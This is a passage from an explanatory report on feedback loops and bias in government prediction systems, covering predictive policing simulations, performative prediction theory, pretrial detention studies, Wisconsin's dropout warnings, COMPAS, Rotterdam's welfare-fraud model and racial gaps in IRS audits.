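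Nobody has measured exactly how much of the harm each cause produced, and Amnesty International does not attribute all of it to the discriminatory practices it describes. The evidence suggests that the repayment rules and fraud labels caused most of the financial damage, while the model helped to concentrate it on poor, single-parent and foreign households. Random checks under the same rules would still have ruined families, whereas the model's checks would mostly have led to small bills and late payments if the repayment rule had been proportional.

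Australia's Robodebt scheme supports this reading, because it did widespread harm without a model that learned from its own output. From 2015 it compared welfare payments with past tax returns and raised debts automatically, using a simple formula that contained a basic error. According to Bouwmeester, about 470,000 people received wrongful demands.

### Baltimore: forecasts against hot-spot maps

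The newest evidence on policing also comes from a simulation, but one with a fairer comparison than the Oakland study's. Semsar and colleagues tested whether PredPol's algorithm creates more bias than hot-spot policing, the older practice of sending officers to places with a lot of recent crime. They used real crime records from Baltimore, a largely segregated city whose police began using predictive tools around 2018.

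They compared PredPol with two versions of a hot-spot map, which smooths past crimes into areas of high and low density. One version used the past month of records and the other used a year or more, as PredPol did. The simulation started on 1 January 2019 and ran for 300 days:

1. Each method assigned officers to neighbourhoods on the basis of the crimes known so far.
2. Officers had a chance of discovering each real crime in their neighbourhood. One officer had a 50 per cent chance, two had 75 per cent and three had 87.5 per cent.
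3. In half of the scenarios, the public also reported 40 per cent of crimes, wherever the officers were.
4. The discovered and reported crimes joined the records for the next day's assignment.

The researchers created eight scenarios by varying the number of officers (40 or 400), whether there were public reports, and the type of crime (all crimes or only aggravated assault). They ran each scenario 20 times.

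PredPol did better on average. It led officers to the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. In six it had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime, and in five it had the smallest gap in police presence alone. This supports the argument that critics should compare an algorithm with what it replaces.

The changes over time were less favourable to PredPol. The table gives the number of scenarios, out of eight, in which each kind of inequality grew during the 300 days.

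| Inequality that grew | PredPol | Hot-spot map, one month | Hot-spot map, a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighbourhoods, in police presence | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between Black and white neighbourhoods, relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between Black and white neighbourhoods, in police presence | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Inequality also grew fastest under PredPol on most measures. Its lead in accuracy faded, and on the last day the hot-spot map with the longer history found the largest share of crimes in six of the eight scenarios. A city that judged the methods after a month might therefore choose differently from one that waited a year. Semsar and colleagues did not extend the run, because changes in crime itself would have become hard to separate from the effect of feedback.

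The bias did not always run in the direction the Oakland study would suggest. With records of all crimes, PredPol increasingly sent officers to white neighbourhoods, and most of the neighbourhoods whose share of officers exceeded their share of crime, such as Mount Vernon and Canton, were white. With records of aggravated assault alone, it shifted officers towards Black neighbourhoods such as Sandtown-Winchester. Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most of the simulations. So the choice of which crimes to forecast can determine which residents the errors affect, and a result from one city is a poor guide to another.

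The simulation treats Baltimore's crime records as complete and accurate. If police had already missed crime in some neighbourhoods, the study would count extra patrols there as unfair. The simulation also assumes that people report crime at the same rate everywhere and that patrols never deter anyone. Computer programs also produced the hot-spot maps, so the study does not test the judgement of a sergeant who knows the area.

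An earlier simulation by Chapman and colleagues (2022), as described by Semsar and colleagues, isolates the loop more clearly. It scattered invented crimes at random over a map, so no area was worse than another. PredPol's algorithm sent police to the ten areas it ranked highest, and clear hotspots had appeared after 48 simulated days. When Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback from patrols, no hotspots formed. Police could visit only ten areas however similar the rankings were, so the limited number of patrols may have caused the pattern as much as the algorithm did.

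### Bogotá: a lasting error without a loop

In Akpinar and colleagues' simulation of Bogotá, uneven reporting by victims distorted the forecasts even though the data included no arrests or patrol discoveries. A simple moving average and a more complex PredPol-type model went wrong in the same way, so the error did not depend on one forecasting method. Such an error can last for years.

Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries a month, but victims report 60 in one and 20 in the other. A forecast based on reports will rate the first district three times as dangerous year after year, even if police never patrol either one. The records will match the forecast.

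If a police force's forecasts create a feedback loop, its crime records should change after the forecasts begin to direct patrols. Critics often point out that the forecasts repeatedly identify the same neighbourhoods and that the records repeatedly match them. Steady underreporting elsewhere or a real difference in crime would produce the same pattern.

### PredPol's forecasts in Plainfield

In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), The Markup compared 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with later crime reports. PredPol, since renamed Geolitica, had made the forecasts in 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, under half a per cent, matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported to the police.

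In Plainfield more than 99 per cent of these forecasts had no matching report, which counts against a simple version of the self-confirmation argument, in which officers see one forecast after another come true. But a loop like the one in the urn model can form even when few forecasts come true, if police visits lead to a few more recorded incidents than there would otherwise have been and this repeats over many retrainings.

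The Markup looked only at forecasts for places that the police had not patrolled. This made the analysis a cleaner test of accuracy, since no patrol could have deterred the predicted crime, but it also left out the cases in which a loop could arise. To look for a loop, an investigator would have to compare the success rates of patrolled and unpatrolled forecasts, and separate the crimes that officers discovered from those that the public reported. Plainfield would be a poor place to try this, because a police captain there told The Markup that the department had rarely used the forecasts, if at all.

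The low rate also does not by itself show that the forecasts were poor, because each covered a small area for a few hours, and serious crime is rare at that scale. If a given box has a burglary once in every 500 shifts, even a forecaster who knows the true risk will be right only 0.2 per cent of the time. To judge whether the forecasts were useful, one would need to know how often boxes chosen at random, or by an experienced officer, would have matched a crime.

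### Police forecasts still in use

The best-known American systems are no longer in use. Chicago had abandoned its list of people at risk of shooting someone or being shot by early 2020, and Los Angeles stopped using PredPol the same year. Geolitica, the company that made PredPol, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, took over parts of the business. It also sells ResourceRouter, a patrol-planning product developed from HunchLab.

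Police still use forecasting software. Semsar and colleagues write in 2026 that Baltimore's police have been using predictive tools without first evaluating how the tools might behave over time in that city. In Britain, Amnesty's UK branch found in 2025 that almost three-quarters of police forces had used software to forecast crime in particular places, and that fewer had used it to score individuals. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned systems that rely solely on a profile or personality traits to predict whether a person will offend. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, which are the kind that the urn model and the Baltimore simulation describe. The United States has no national register of police forecasting tools, so there is no reliable count for 2026.

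### The measurement still missing

None of these studies follows a deployed system through several retrainings and compares the results with those from a similar area that did not use the system. The Los Angeles trial mixed the records from algorithm days and analyst days. The Dutch scorecards cover several retrainings, but Toeslagen used the model nationwide, so there is no comparison group to show whether the citizenship indicator lost its weight because of the new training examples or because the website had improved.

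A police force could fill the gap with a trial. It would use forecasts to direct patrols in ten districts, use a fixed patrol rota in ten similar ones, and keep the two sets of records separate. Every six months for three years, it would retrain one copy of the model on each set, but direct patrols using only the copy trained on records from the forecast districts. It would also have to ask residents in all twenty districts which crimes they had suffered, because police records would partly reflect where officers had been.

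If there were a feedback loop, the first copy would drift further from the survey results with each retraining, and the second would not. If both were wrong by a steady amount, the cause would more likely be uneven reporting, as in Bogotá. Drug possession would need a different measure, because there is rarely a victim to survey.

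## Do predictions change the people they are about?

If a court jails a man because of a high risk score, and he loses his job and later steals to pay the rent, the prediction has helped cause the crime. Anyone who checks the prediction accurately will still find that he reoffended.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the mathematics of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. In its opening example, a bank rates a loan applicant as likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

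### Retraining on outcomes the model helped to cause

Developers normally assume that their cases come from a fixed source. They describe a model by a set of numbers, θ, and look for the θ with the smallest average error on those cases. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. They write D(θ) for the cases that appear once an agency is using model θ, and they judge the model by its "performative risk":

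PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is about one case, for example by squaring the gap between the predicted and the actual outcome. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases the developer tests them on. Agencies rarely know how people will respond to a model, so they usually just retrain. They use the model, collect the new outcomes, fit a new model to them and repeat.

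In this invented example, 20 per cent of a group of defendants would reoffend if courts had no scores. Courts treat people with higher scores more harshly, and this treatment adds half the score to their chance of reoffending. A score of *s* then leads to a reoffending rate of 0.20 + 0.5*s*.

| Round of training | Score | Reoffending rate that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
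| 3 | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.3875 |
| Limit | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When the prediction reaches 0.40, retraining no longer changes it, and Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. The model is also perfectly calibrated, since it predicts that 40 per cent will reoffend and 40 per cent do. But using the model has doubled the reoffending rate, which was 20 per cent without scores. No test of accuracy on current cases can detect this, because the courts stopped observing the rate without scores when they began using the model.

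In the first round, the model predicts that 20 per cent will reoffend, but 30 per cent do. This discrepancy is a warning sign, but retraining then removes it. An agency could also easily mistake it for ordinary drift. Fybish and Susnjak point out that data also change for reasons unrelated to a model, such as an ageing population.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively optimal" if it has the smallest performative risk. A stable model need not be optimal in this sense. In the example, the average squared error is 0.20 + 0.10*s*, which is 0.24 at the stable score of 0.40 and 0.20 if the model gives everybody a score of zero. A score of zero is wrong about the 20 per cent who reoffend anyway, but it avoids the harsh treatment that makes others reoffend.

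That happens to be good for the defendants, but "optimal" means only that prediction error is lowest. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias grows with the model's prediction. The optimal model exaggerates the bias, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the research that followed, describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data those models induce. The model that settles at 0.40 meets this aim quite well.

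Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, where:

- ε is the sensitivity, or how far the data move when the model changes. In the example, raising the score by 0.10 raises reoffending by 0.05, so ε is 0.5.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, the least amount by which it curves upwards. A loss with enough curvature has one clearly best model for any given data. For squared error, γ is 2.
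- β is the smoothness of the loss, a limit on how quickly its slope can change when the model or the data change. For squared error, β is also 2.

The ratio γ/β is therefore 1, and the sensitivity of 0.5 is below it. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by εβ/γ, so the distance halves from 0.20 to 0.10 and then to 0.05. If harsh treatment added the whole score, ε would be 1 and the scores would climb from 0.20 to 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00. Everybody would then reoffend, so the model would again be perfectly calibrated.

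The theorem assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whichever model the agency used before it, so it leaves out lasting harm. A defendant who gets a criminal record because of one model still has it after the court replaces that model.

### How a harmful model can pass its tests

A doctor may withhold a treatment from patients who seem unlikely to live long. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model used to make this decision can harm patients and still look accurate afterwards.

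In one example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model to predict six-month survival. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited.

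In an invented example, a hospital has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. If all of them get radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow tumours and 40 with fast ones survive for six months. Without it, 60 with slow tumours still survive that long, but only 20 with fast ones do. The hospital checks its model with a common measure called the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died (a tie counts as half). Under the new policy, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, but 20 more patients die within six months.

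The proof covers a simple setting in which a model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody. If the treatment never does harm and doctors now reserve it for patients with a good prognosis, the AUC cannot fall. If they previously treated everybody, any patients who lose a treatment that was helping them are worse off. Both results hold however accurate the model was on the old records. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations with values they considered reasonable, and found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

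They also proved that if a model is calibrated both on the old records and after doctors start using it, then using it has not changed outcomes. Either the treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for people for whom it made no difference. Agencies can use this result as a limited test. The stable court model fits the outcomes that occur when it is used but would not have fitted the original records, so an agency that kept its first model and those records could see that something had changed. The agency would still have to find out whether the model caused the change.

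Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data, and their setting is much simpler than a court or a benefits office, where officials treated people differently long before they had a model. But they did prove that good accuracy after launch is not evidence that a model is safe. They note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance.

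### What detention does to defendants

How closely a real court could resemble the invented one depends partly on how jail affects people. Economists and legal scholars have studied this for defendants awaiting trial. They estimated the effect of detention, whatever led to it, not the effect of a risk score.

Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2017), in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, examined 380,689 misdemeanor cases in Harris County, Texas, from 2008 to 2013. About 53 per cent of the defendants were still in jail a week after their bail hearing, and their bail was typically a few thousand dollars or less. Courts convicted 79 per cent of the detained defendants and 56 per cent of those released, but the detained group also had longer criminal records and less money.

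To allow for this, the researchers compared defendants with the same charge, similar records, the same postcode and exactly the same bail. The gap in convictions shrank from 24 percentage points to 14. Guilty pleas accounted for nearly all of the remaining gap. Prosecutors routinely offer people in jail on minor charges a sentence of time already served, or probation, so pleading guilty can be the quickest way to get out. The effect on convictions was about 20 points for people with no earlier charges in the county and 9 points for the rest.

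People who can't find $500 may differ from those who can in ways that court files don't show, so Heaton and colleagues also compared defendants by the day of their hearing. Average bail was almost identical on Tuesdays and Thursdays, at about $2,300, but 44.2 per cent of Thursday's defendants got out compared with 40.6 per cent of Tuesday's, probably because friends and relatives find it easier to bring cash at a weekend. By this method, they estimated that detention raised the chance of conviction by 20 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 5 to 36. The method is fragile because a 20-point effect on the extra 3.6 per cent of defendants released changes the overall conviction rate by only 0.7 points, and a small hidden difference between the Tuesday and Thursday groups could produce the same gap.

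Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges to test an algorithm, but such differences can also show what jail does to defendants. *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang 2016; final version 2018) measures this using the near-random assignment of cases to bail judges in Philadelphia and Miami. Suppose a strict judge detains 20 of 100 defendants and a lenient one detains 10 of 100 similar people. If courts later convict 56 people in the strict judge's group and 55 in the lenient judge's, the 10 extra detentions led to 1 extra conviction, so detention raised the chance of conviction by 10 percentage points.

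Dobbie and colleagues also found that detention led to more convictions, mainly through guilty pleas. This is the most reliable result in the research, because data from two cities and a Texas county, compared in three different ways, all show an increase. Dobbie and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that detention reduced formal employment. In a later review of the costs of the American pretrial system, Dobbie and Yang (2021) put the drop at nearly 10 percentage points. The estimate applies to "marginal" defendants, whom some judges would detain and others release, so it may not hold for people whom every judge would jail.

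The findings on later crime conflict. In Harris County, detained defendants at first had fewer new minor charges than similar defendants who were released, because they were in jail, but within a month of the hearing they had more. After 18 months, they had about 30 per cent more new felony charges and 20 per cent more new misdemeanour charges. Dobbie and colleagues found that detention reduced crime before trial but had no detectable effect on future crime.

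The Harris County result on later crime depends entirely on the comparison of similar defendants. When Heaton and colleagues tried the day-of-hearing method, they estimated a 15 per cent rise in felonies, but the margin, from −59 to 219 per cent, was too wide to be useful. They cite another Harris County study, by Michael Mueller-Smith, which used random assignment to judges and found that incarceration increased new charges, but they also cite earlier work on imprisonment that found no such effect. The results could also differ because Heaton and colleagues studied only misdemeanours. Even a real rise in charges need not mean a rise in crime. Heaton and colleagues suggest that a prosecutor may pursue a doubtful case against someone with a recent conviction and drop the same case against someone without one.

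### From detention back to the score

A score's effect on conviction depends on both the effect of detention and how often the score changes the judge's decision. If a high score makes detention 10 percentage points more likely, and detention makes conviction 14 points more likely, the score raises the chance of conviction by 1.4 points.

The Harris County figures also allow a rough check on the invented court, where treatment added half the score to the risk. They imply about 13 new felony charges per 100 released defendants over 18 months, and about 17 per 100 similar defendants who were detained. If each charge belongs to a different person, and a score of 0 means certain release and a score of 1 certain detention, the court's response adds only 0.04 times the score to the risk. Retraining would then raise the felony rate from 13 per cent to about 13.5. So even if the disputed finding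 on later crime is right, a bail model is unlikely to double the crime it predicts, at least through a single spell in jail.

The loop more plausibly works through the effect on convictions. A conviction stays on a person's record, and courts use records to judge risk. Harris County did this with a printed schedule instead of a learned model. Bail started at $500 for a low-level offence by someone with no record and rose in steps of $500 with the seriousness of the charge and the number of previous convictions, up to $5,000. Someone who pleaded guilty to get out of jail would therefore usually face higher bail next time. About 35 per cent of defendants with bail of $500 or less stayed in jail, compared with 70 per cent of those with bail above $2,500. Other factors, such as the seriousness of the charges, must explain some of that difference, and the study did not follow defendants from one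 arrest to the next. Still, Harris County had every step of the loop, and a person could go through it without having committed the first offence.

Detention, by contrast, prevents missed court dates, the outcome that the New York bail simulation was trained to predict, because a defendant in jail has little chance to miss a hearing. Dobbie and Yang conclude that the reduction in missed dates is real but too small to justify the economic harm to the people detained.

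### Predictions that prevent what they predict

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that an epidemic forecast may later seem wrong largely because a government acted on it.

Retraining can undo part of such a success. Suppose that 40 per cent of a group of defendants would miss their hearings without reminders, and that a court sends more reminders to people with higher scores, which lowers the rate of missed hearings by half the score in percentage points. The first model predicts 40 per cent, and only 20 per cent miss their hearings. If a developer sees the error and retrains the model, it predicts 20 per cent, so the court sends fewer reminders and the rate rises to 30 per cent. After further rounds of retraining, the prediction and the rate both settle at about 27 per cent. The model is now accurate, but the reminders prevent a third fewer missed hearings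 than they did under the first model.

When the response to a prediction is all or nothing, the scores may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case in which a predicted probability of one half or more prevents the outcome and any lower prediction guarantees it. Retraining then alternates forever between predicting the outcome for everybody and predicting it for nobody.

Researchers disagree about what to do with such effects. According to Fybish and Susnjak, some see them as a potential benefit, while others want to model people's responses and correct for them. They cite Khosrowi, who rejects both positions because the first may let values undermine a model's credibility and the second may give up real benefits. The court with the reminders would avoid much of this dilemma by using a method that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend, in which the developer estimates each person's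 risk under each possible decision, here 40 per cent with no reminders and 20 per cent with the full set. The court can use the first estimate to see who needs help, and that estimate doesn't fall just because the help is working. To keep it up to date, though, the court would need recent outcomes for some people who got no reminders.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023 the US state of Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which scored middle-school students on their chance of finishing high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) write that a high-risk label should be a "self-negating" prophecy, one that leads to the student graduating on time after all. They followed about 215,000 students to see whether the labels had this effect.

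The system ranked students well. Nearly 97 per cent of students labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those labelled moderate and under 70 per cent of those labelled high. Students consistently did better than their scores implied, which could be because the warnings worked or because the model was badly fitted.

Perdomo and colleagues used the cut-offs between the labels to separate the two. Students just on either side of a cut-off have almost the same score, so which label they get is largely a matter of chance. This design measures the effect of the label itself, including whatever schools did or failed to do about it, whereas the bail studies measured the effect of a decision on people.

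| Change of label | Change in on-time graduation | 95 per cent interval | Students near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

These results are compatible with no effect, but also with a large one, since 4.8 points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school with a fairly low graduation rate and one with an above-average rate. A study would need roughly four times as many students near the cut-off to detect an effect of that size reliably. The design also can't measure effects on students far from the cut-offs, who may respond differently.

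Earlier trials of similar systems found little effect. In one, the US Department of Education randomly chose about half of 73 schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or students with low grades.

One explanation is that a warning did not guarantee a student any help, and a warning alone can't keep a student from dropping out. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first but did not require it, and Liu and colleagues note that nobody systematically recorded what schools did for the students.

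A label might also do harm by lowering teachers' or students' expectations. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes an objection from Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee student who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk: "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them." The estimates show no such harm on average, though they can't rule out a small amount.

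The scores could also have led schools to help the wrong students. Among students whose real chance of graduating was 80 per cent, White students had scores of around 0.35 and non-White students around 0.6. A lower score meant a higher predicted risk, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first.

Perdomo and colleagues doubt that the state needed individual scores. Just five schools accounted for 10 per cent of Wisconsin's dropouts. A model that used only facts about schools and districts, such as their size and budget, identified students for extra help at least as well as the individual scores did. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach was also "much more actionable", since the state could direct money or training to a whole school. The researchers assume that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely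 to graduate. Their argument also depends on how segregated Wisconsin's school districts are, and they caution against applying it to places as different as New York City.

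## Can anyone tell whether a system is biased?

Researchers could measure the racial gap in Wisconsin's dropout scores because they had each student's race and knew who had graduated. A fraud office often has neither kind of information. It learns whether a claim was correct only if someone checks it, and it may hold no data on ethnicity.

Developers usually test a model by setting aside some past cases and counting how often it correctly predicts their recorded outcomes. If officials wrongly recorded fraud against people who didn't answer letters, a model that flags such people will score well, because the test compares its predictions with those mistaken records. If an earlier model helped select the past cases, that selection also affects the test.

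The test also leaves out people whom nobody checked. In an invented example, a model flags 100 of 1,000 claimants in each of two groups, and inspectors find 30 wrong claims in each, so the test shows no difference between the groups. Among the 900 unflagged people in each group, 10 in the first and 120 in the second also have wrong claims. The model has therefore caught 30 of 40 wrong claims in the first group (75 per cent) and 30 of 150 in the second (20 per cent). The agency could discover this by checking 100 randomly chosen unflagged people in each group, where it would find about 1 wrong claim in the first group and 13 in the second.

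### COMPAS and two definitions of a fair score

Even when outcomes are known for everyone, people can disagree about whether a score is biased. The best-known dispute is over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. The table gives its results for general reoffending, where "higher risk" means a medium or high score.

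| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those not rearrested | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled lower risk, among those rearrested | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among those labelled higher risk | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica based its accusation of bias on the second and third rows. As Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* summarises it, COMPAS was almost twice as likely to wrongly label Black defendants high-risk, and almost twice as likely to wrongly label white defendants low-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that defendants with the same score had about the same chance of a new arrest, whatever their race. The last row supports this. In the terms used for Amsterdam's model, ProPublica compared false positive rates, while Northpointe relied on calibration.

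Both sets of figures were right, and a small example shows why. Suppose a score labels people as high or low risk. In each of two groups, police later rearrest 60 per cent of those labelled high risk and 20 per cent of those labelled low risk, so the score is calibrated. Each group has 100 people, but police rearrest 50 in group A and 30 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, rearrested | 45 | 15 |
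| High risk, not rearrested | 30 | 10 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 5 | 15 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 20 | 60 |

The false positive rate is 60 per cent in group A (30 out of 50) and 14 per cent in group B (10 out of 70). The developer could lower group A's rate by relabelling some of its high-risk people as low risk. But police would rearrest about 60 per cent of the people relabelled, so a low-risk label would then mean a higher risk of rearrest in group A than in group B.

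The general rule follows from the definitions:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − h)/h × c

- p is the base rate, the share of the group with a recorded rearrest.
- h is the share of people labelled high risk who are rearrested.
- c is the share of rearrested people whom the score had labelled high risk.

Suppose a risk score predicts an outcome that occurs in 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and 60% of the people it labels high risk in each group go on to have that outcome. If it labels 90% of the people who have the outcome in group A as high risk, but only 50% in group B, then its false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome who are labelled high risk, is 60% for group A and 14% for group B. Even if the score identified the same share in both groups, the false positive rates would have to differ because the base rates differ, unless the score never labelled anyone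 high risk by mistake. Better programming can't remove this conflict, so an agency has to decide which kind of error it most wants to equalise.

Neither calibration nor the false positive rate is enough by itself to show whether a system is biased. A court could give every defendant the average rearrest rate of the district they live in. That score would be calibrated, but someone with a clean record would get the same score as a neighbour with ten convictions. False positive rates can mislead too. Suppose 50 people in group A are not rearrested, and the score had labelled 30 of them high risk, a false positive rate of 60 per cent. Police then start arresting many more people in group A for trivial offences, which adds 50 people to the data who are labelled low risk and not rearrested. The rate falls to 30 per cent (30 out of 100), although the 30 people wrongly labelled high risk are no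 better off.

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute also treated a new arrest as a new offence. If police catch a larger share of the reoffenders in one group, that group's recorded reoffending rate will be higher even if both groups reoffend equally often. Court records cannot show how much of the gap between 51 and 39 per cent in Broward County this explains. Random checks could not settle it either, because an inspector cannot visit a released defendant and find out whether he has committed an undetected crime. Benefit claims and tax returns are easier to study because officials can examine any claim or return they choose.

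### What outsiders could learn in Rotterdam

Rotterdam could have tested its welfare-fraud model for bias more easily than anyone else. The model's code included a test for whether it flagged people of a particular gender, age, neighbourhood or relationship status more often than others. According to Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, the city never ran that test, but it did run similar ones, which showed that some groups were overrepresented among the highest scores. It removed some of the proxy variables and kept using the model until 2021. That year a city councillor, Richard Moti, insisted that there was "no bias in both the input and output".

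The city also had evidence that the model was not very accurate. Its own evaluation found the model only 50 per cent better at predicting fraud than random selection. Random checks in Rotterdam found a breach in about 21 per cent of cases, so if the same improvement held for ordinary recipients, 100 checks guided by the model would find about 32 breaches instead of 21. The other 68 people would have done nothing wrong. The model looked worse on a chart that compared the share of rule-breakers it flagged with the share of other people it flagged, at every possible threshold. The two shares were close throughout. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell told Lighthouse Reports that the chart indicated "essentially random guessing".

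Outsiders took a long time to learn any of this. The journalists sent more than 100 information requests across a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Rotterdam gave them the code, the list of inputs and its performance reports, but handed over the working model only when it faced possible court action. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) reports that six years passed between the model's first use and the first full public account of it.

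The city had accidentally disclosed 12,707 training cases, which let the journalists run two kinds of test. They compared how often the model flagged different groups in the original data, and they also changed one characteristic for everyone and scored them again. The two tests can give quite different results. Parents were about 1.7 times as common among people with high scores as in the data overall. But when the journalists made everyone a parent of one child and changed nothing else, the share with high scores was only 1.09 times the normal level. Most of the overrepresentation of parents therefore came from other characteristics that often go with having children, such as having been in a relationship.

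The second test showed a larger gender difference than the first. In the real data, women's average score was about 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only the gender from male to female raised the score by almost 0.02. Other characteristics, perhaps better Dutch, had offset part of the penalty for being a woman, so comparing only the average scores of men and women would have underestimated it.

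These tests show how a person's characteristics affected the model's output, but not whether the people it flagged were more likely to have broken the rules. If parents really broke the rules more often, an accurate model would also flag them more often. To check this, the journalists needed the labels, which showed whom the city had found in breach, and a record of which people the city had chosen at random. Rotterdam withheld both, so only the city could compare error rates between groups.

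### Estimating race when nobody records it

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) got much further in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, a study of about 148 million tax returns for 2014. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, had audited about 780,000 of them. The team included IRS and Treasury staff, so it could use records that journalists could not have obtained. Its first obstacle was that the IRS does not collect data on race.

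The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. In an example with invented numbers, about 12 per cent of taxpayers are Black, so the starting odds that a particular woman is Black are 12 to 88. Black people are three times as likely as others to have her first name, twice as likely to have her surname and four times as likely to live in her neighbourhood. Multiplying 12 by 3, 2 and 4 gives odds of 288 to 88, a probability of about 77 per cent. The method assumes that the three clues are independent among people of the same race, which is not quite true, since relatives share surnames and often live near each other.

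About 77 per cent of taxpayers had an estimated probability of 10 per cent or less of being Black. Only 4.4 per cent had a probability of 90 per cent or more, so the method could confidently identify only a minority of Black taxpayers. The researchers made two calculations from the probabilities instead of sorting people into Black and non-Black. One was likely to understate the gap in audit rates and the other to overstate it.

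Another invented example shows the difference. Area 1 has 800 Black and 200 non-Black taxpayers, and area 2 has 200 Black and 800 non-Black. The IRS audits 29 people in area 1 and 14 in area 2. Suppose it audits 3.24 per cent of Black taxpayers and 1.06 per cent of the others across both areas, a gap of 2.18 percentage points, but the researchers don't know this.

1. The first method counts each audit in area 1 as 0.8 of an audit of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of an audit of someone else, and does the reverse in area 2. This gives audit rates of 2.6 and 1.7 per cent, a gap of 0.9 points. The gap is too small because the method credits non-Black residents with audits that mostly fell on their Black neighbours.
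2. The second method looks at how quickly the audit rate rises with the Black share of the population. The rate is 1.5 points higher in area 1, and the Black share is 0.6 higher, so the estimated gap is 1.5 divided by 0.6, or 2.5 points. This is too large because everyone in area 1, whatever their race, was a little more likely to face an audit.

The true gap lies between the two results if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. Second, among people of the same race, it audits those with higher estimated probabilities more often. Elzayn and colleagues tested these conditions by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. Both conditions held there, and data from six other states gave similar results.

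Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The gap was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, while the IRS audited about 0.5% of returns overall. They found a similar pattern in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and middle incomes and can pay them more than they owe in tax. Black taxpayers claim it more often, and the IRS audits its claimants more than most people. But even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. This difference accounted for 70 to 73 per cent of the overall gap in the researchers' main calculation, and for 32 to 83 per cent under other reasonable ways of dividing up the gap.

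Officials' prejudice was unlikely to be the cause, because a program called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns without human review, and its inputs did not include race. The explanation had to be what the program was designed to detect, or how accurately it detected it.

### What 72,000 random audits revealed

One possible explanation was that Black claimants underpaid by more. Ordinary audits can't test this because the IRS chooses whom to audit. But the IRS also audits a random sample of taxpayers, checking their returns almost line by line, to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. Elzayn and colleagues combined five years of these research audits, 71,878 in all. The sample deliberately overrepresented some kinds of taxpayer, so they weighted the results to represent the population.

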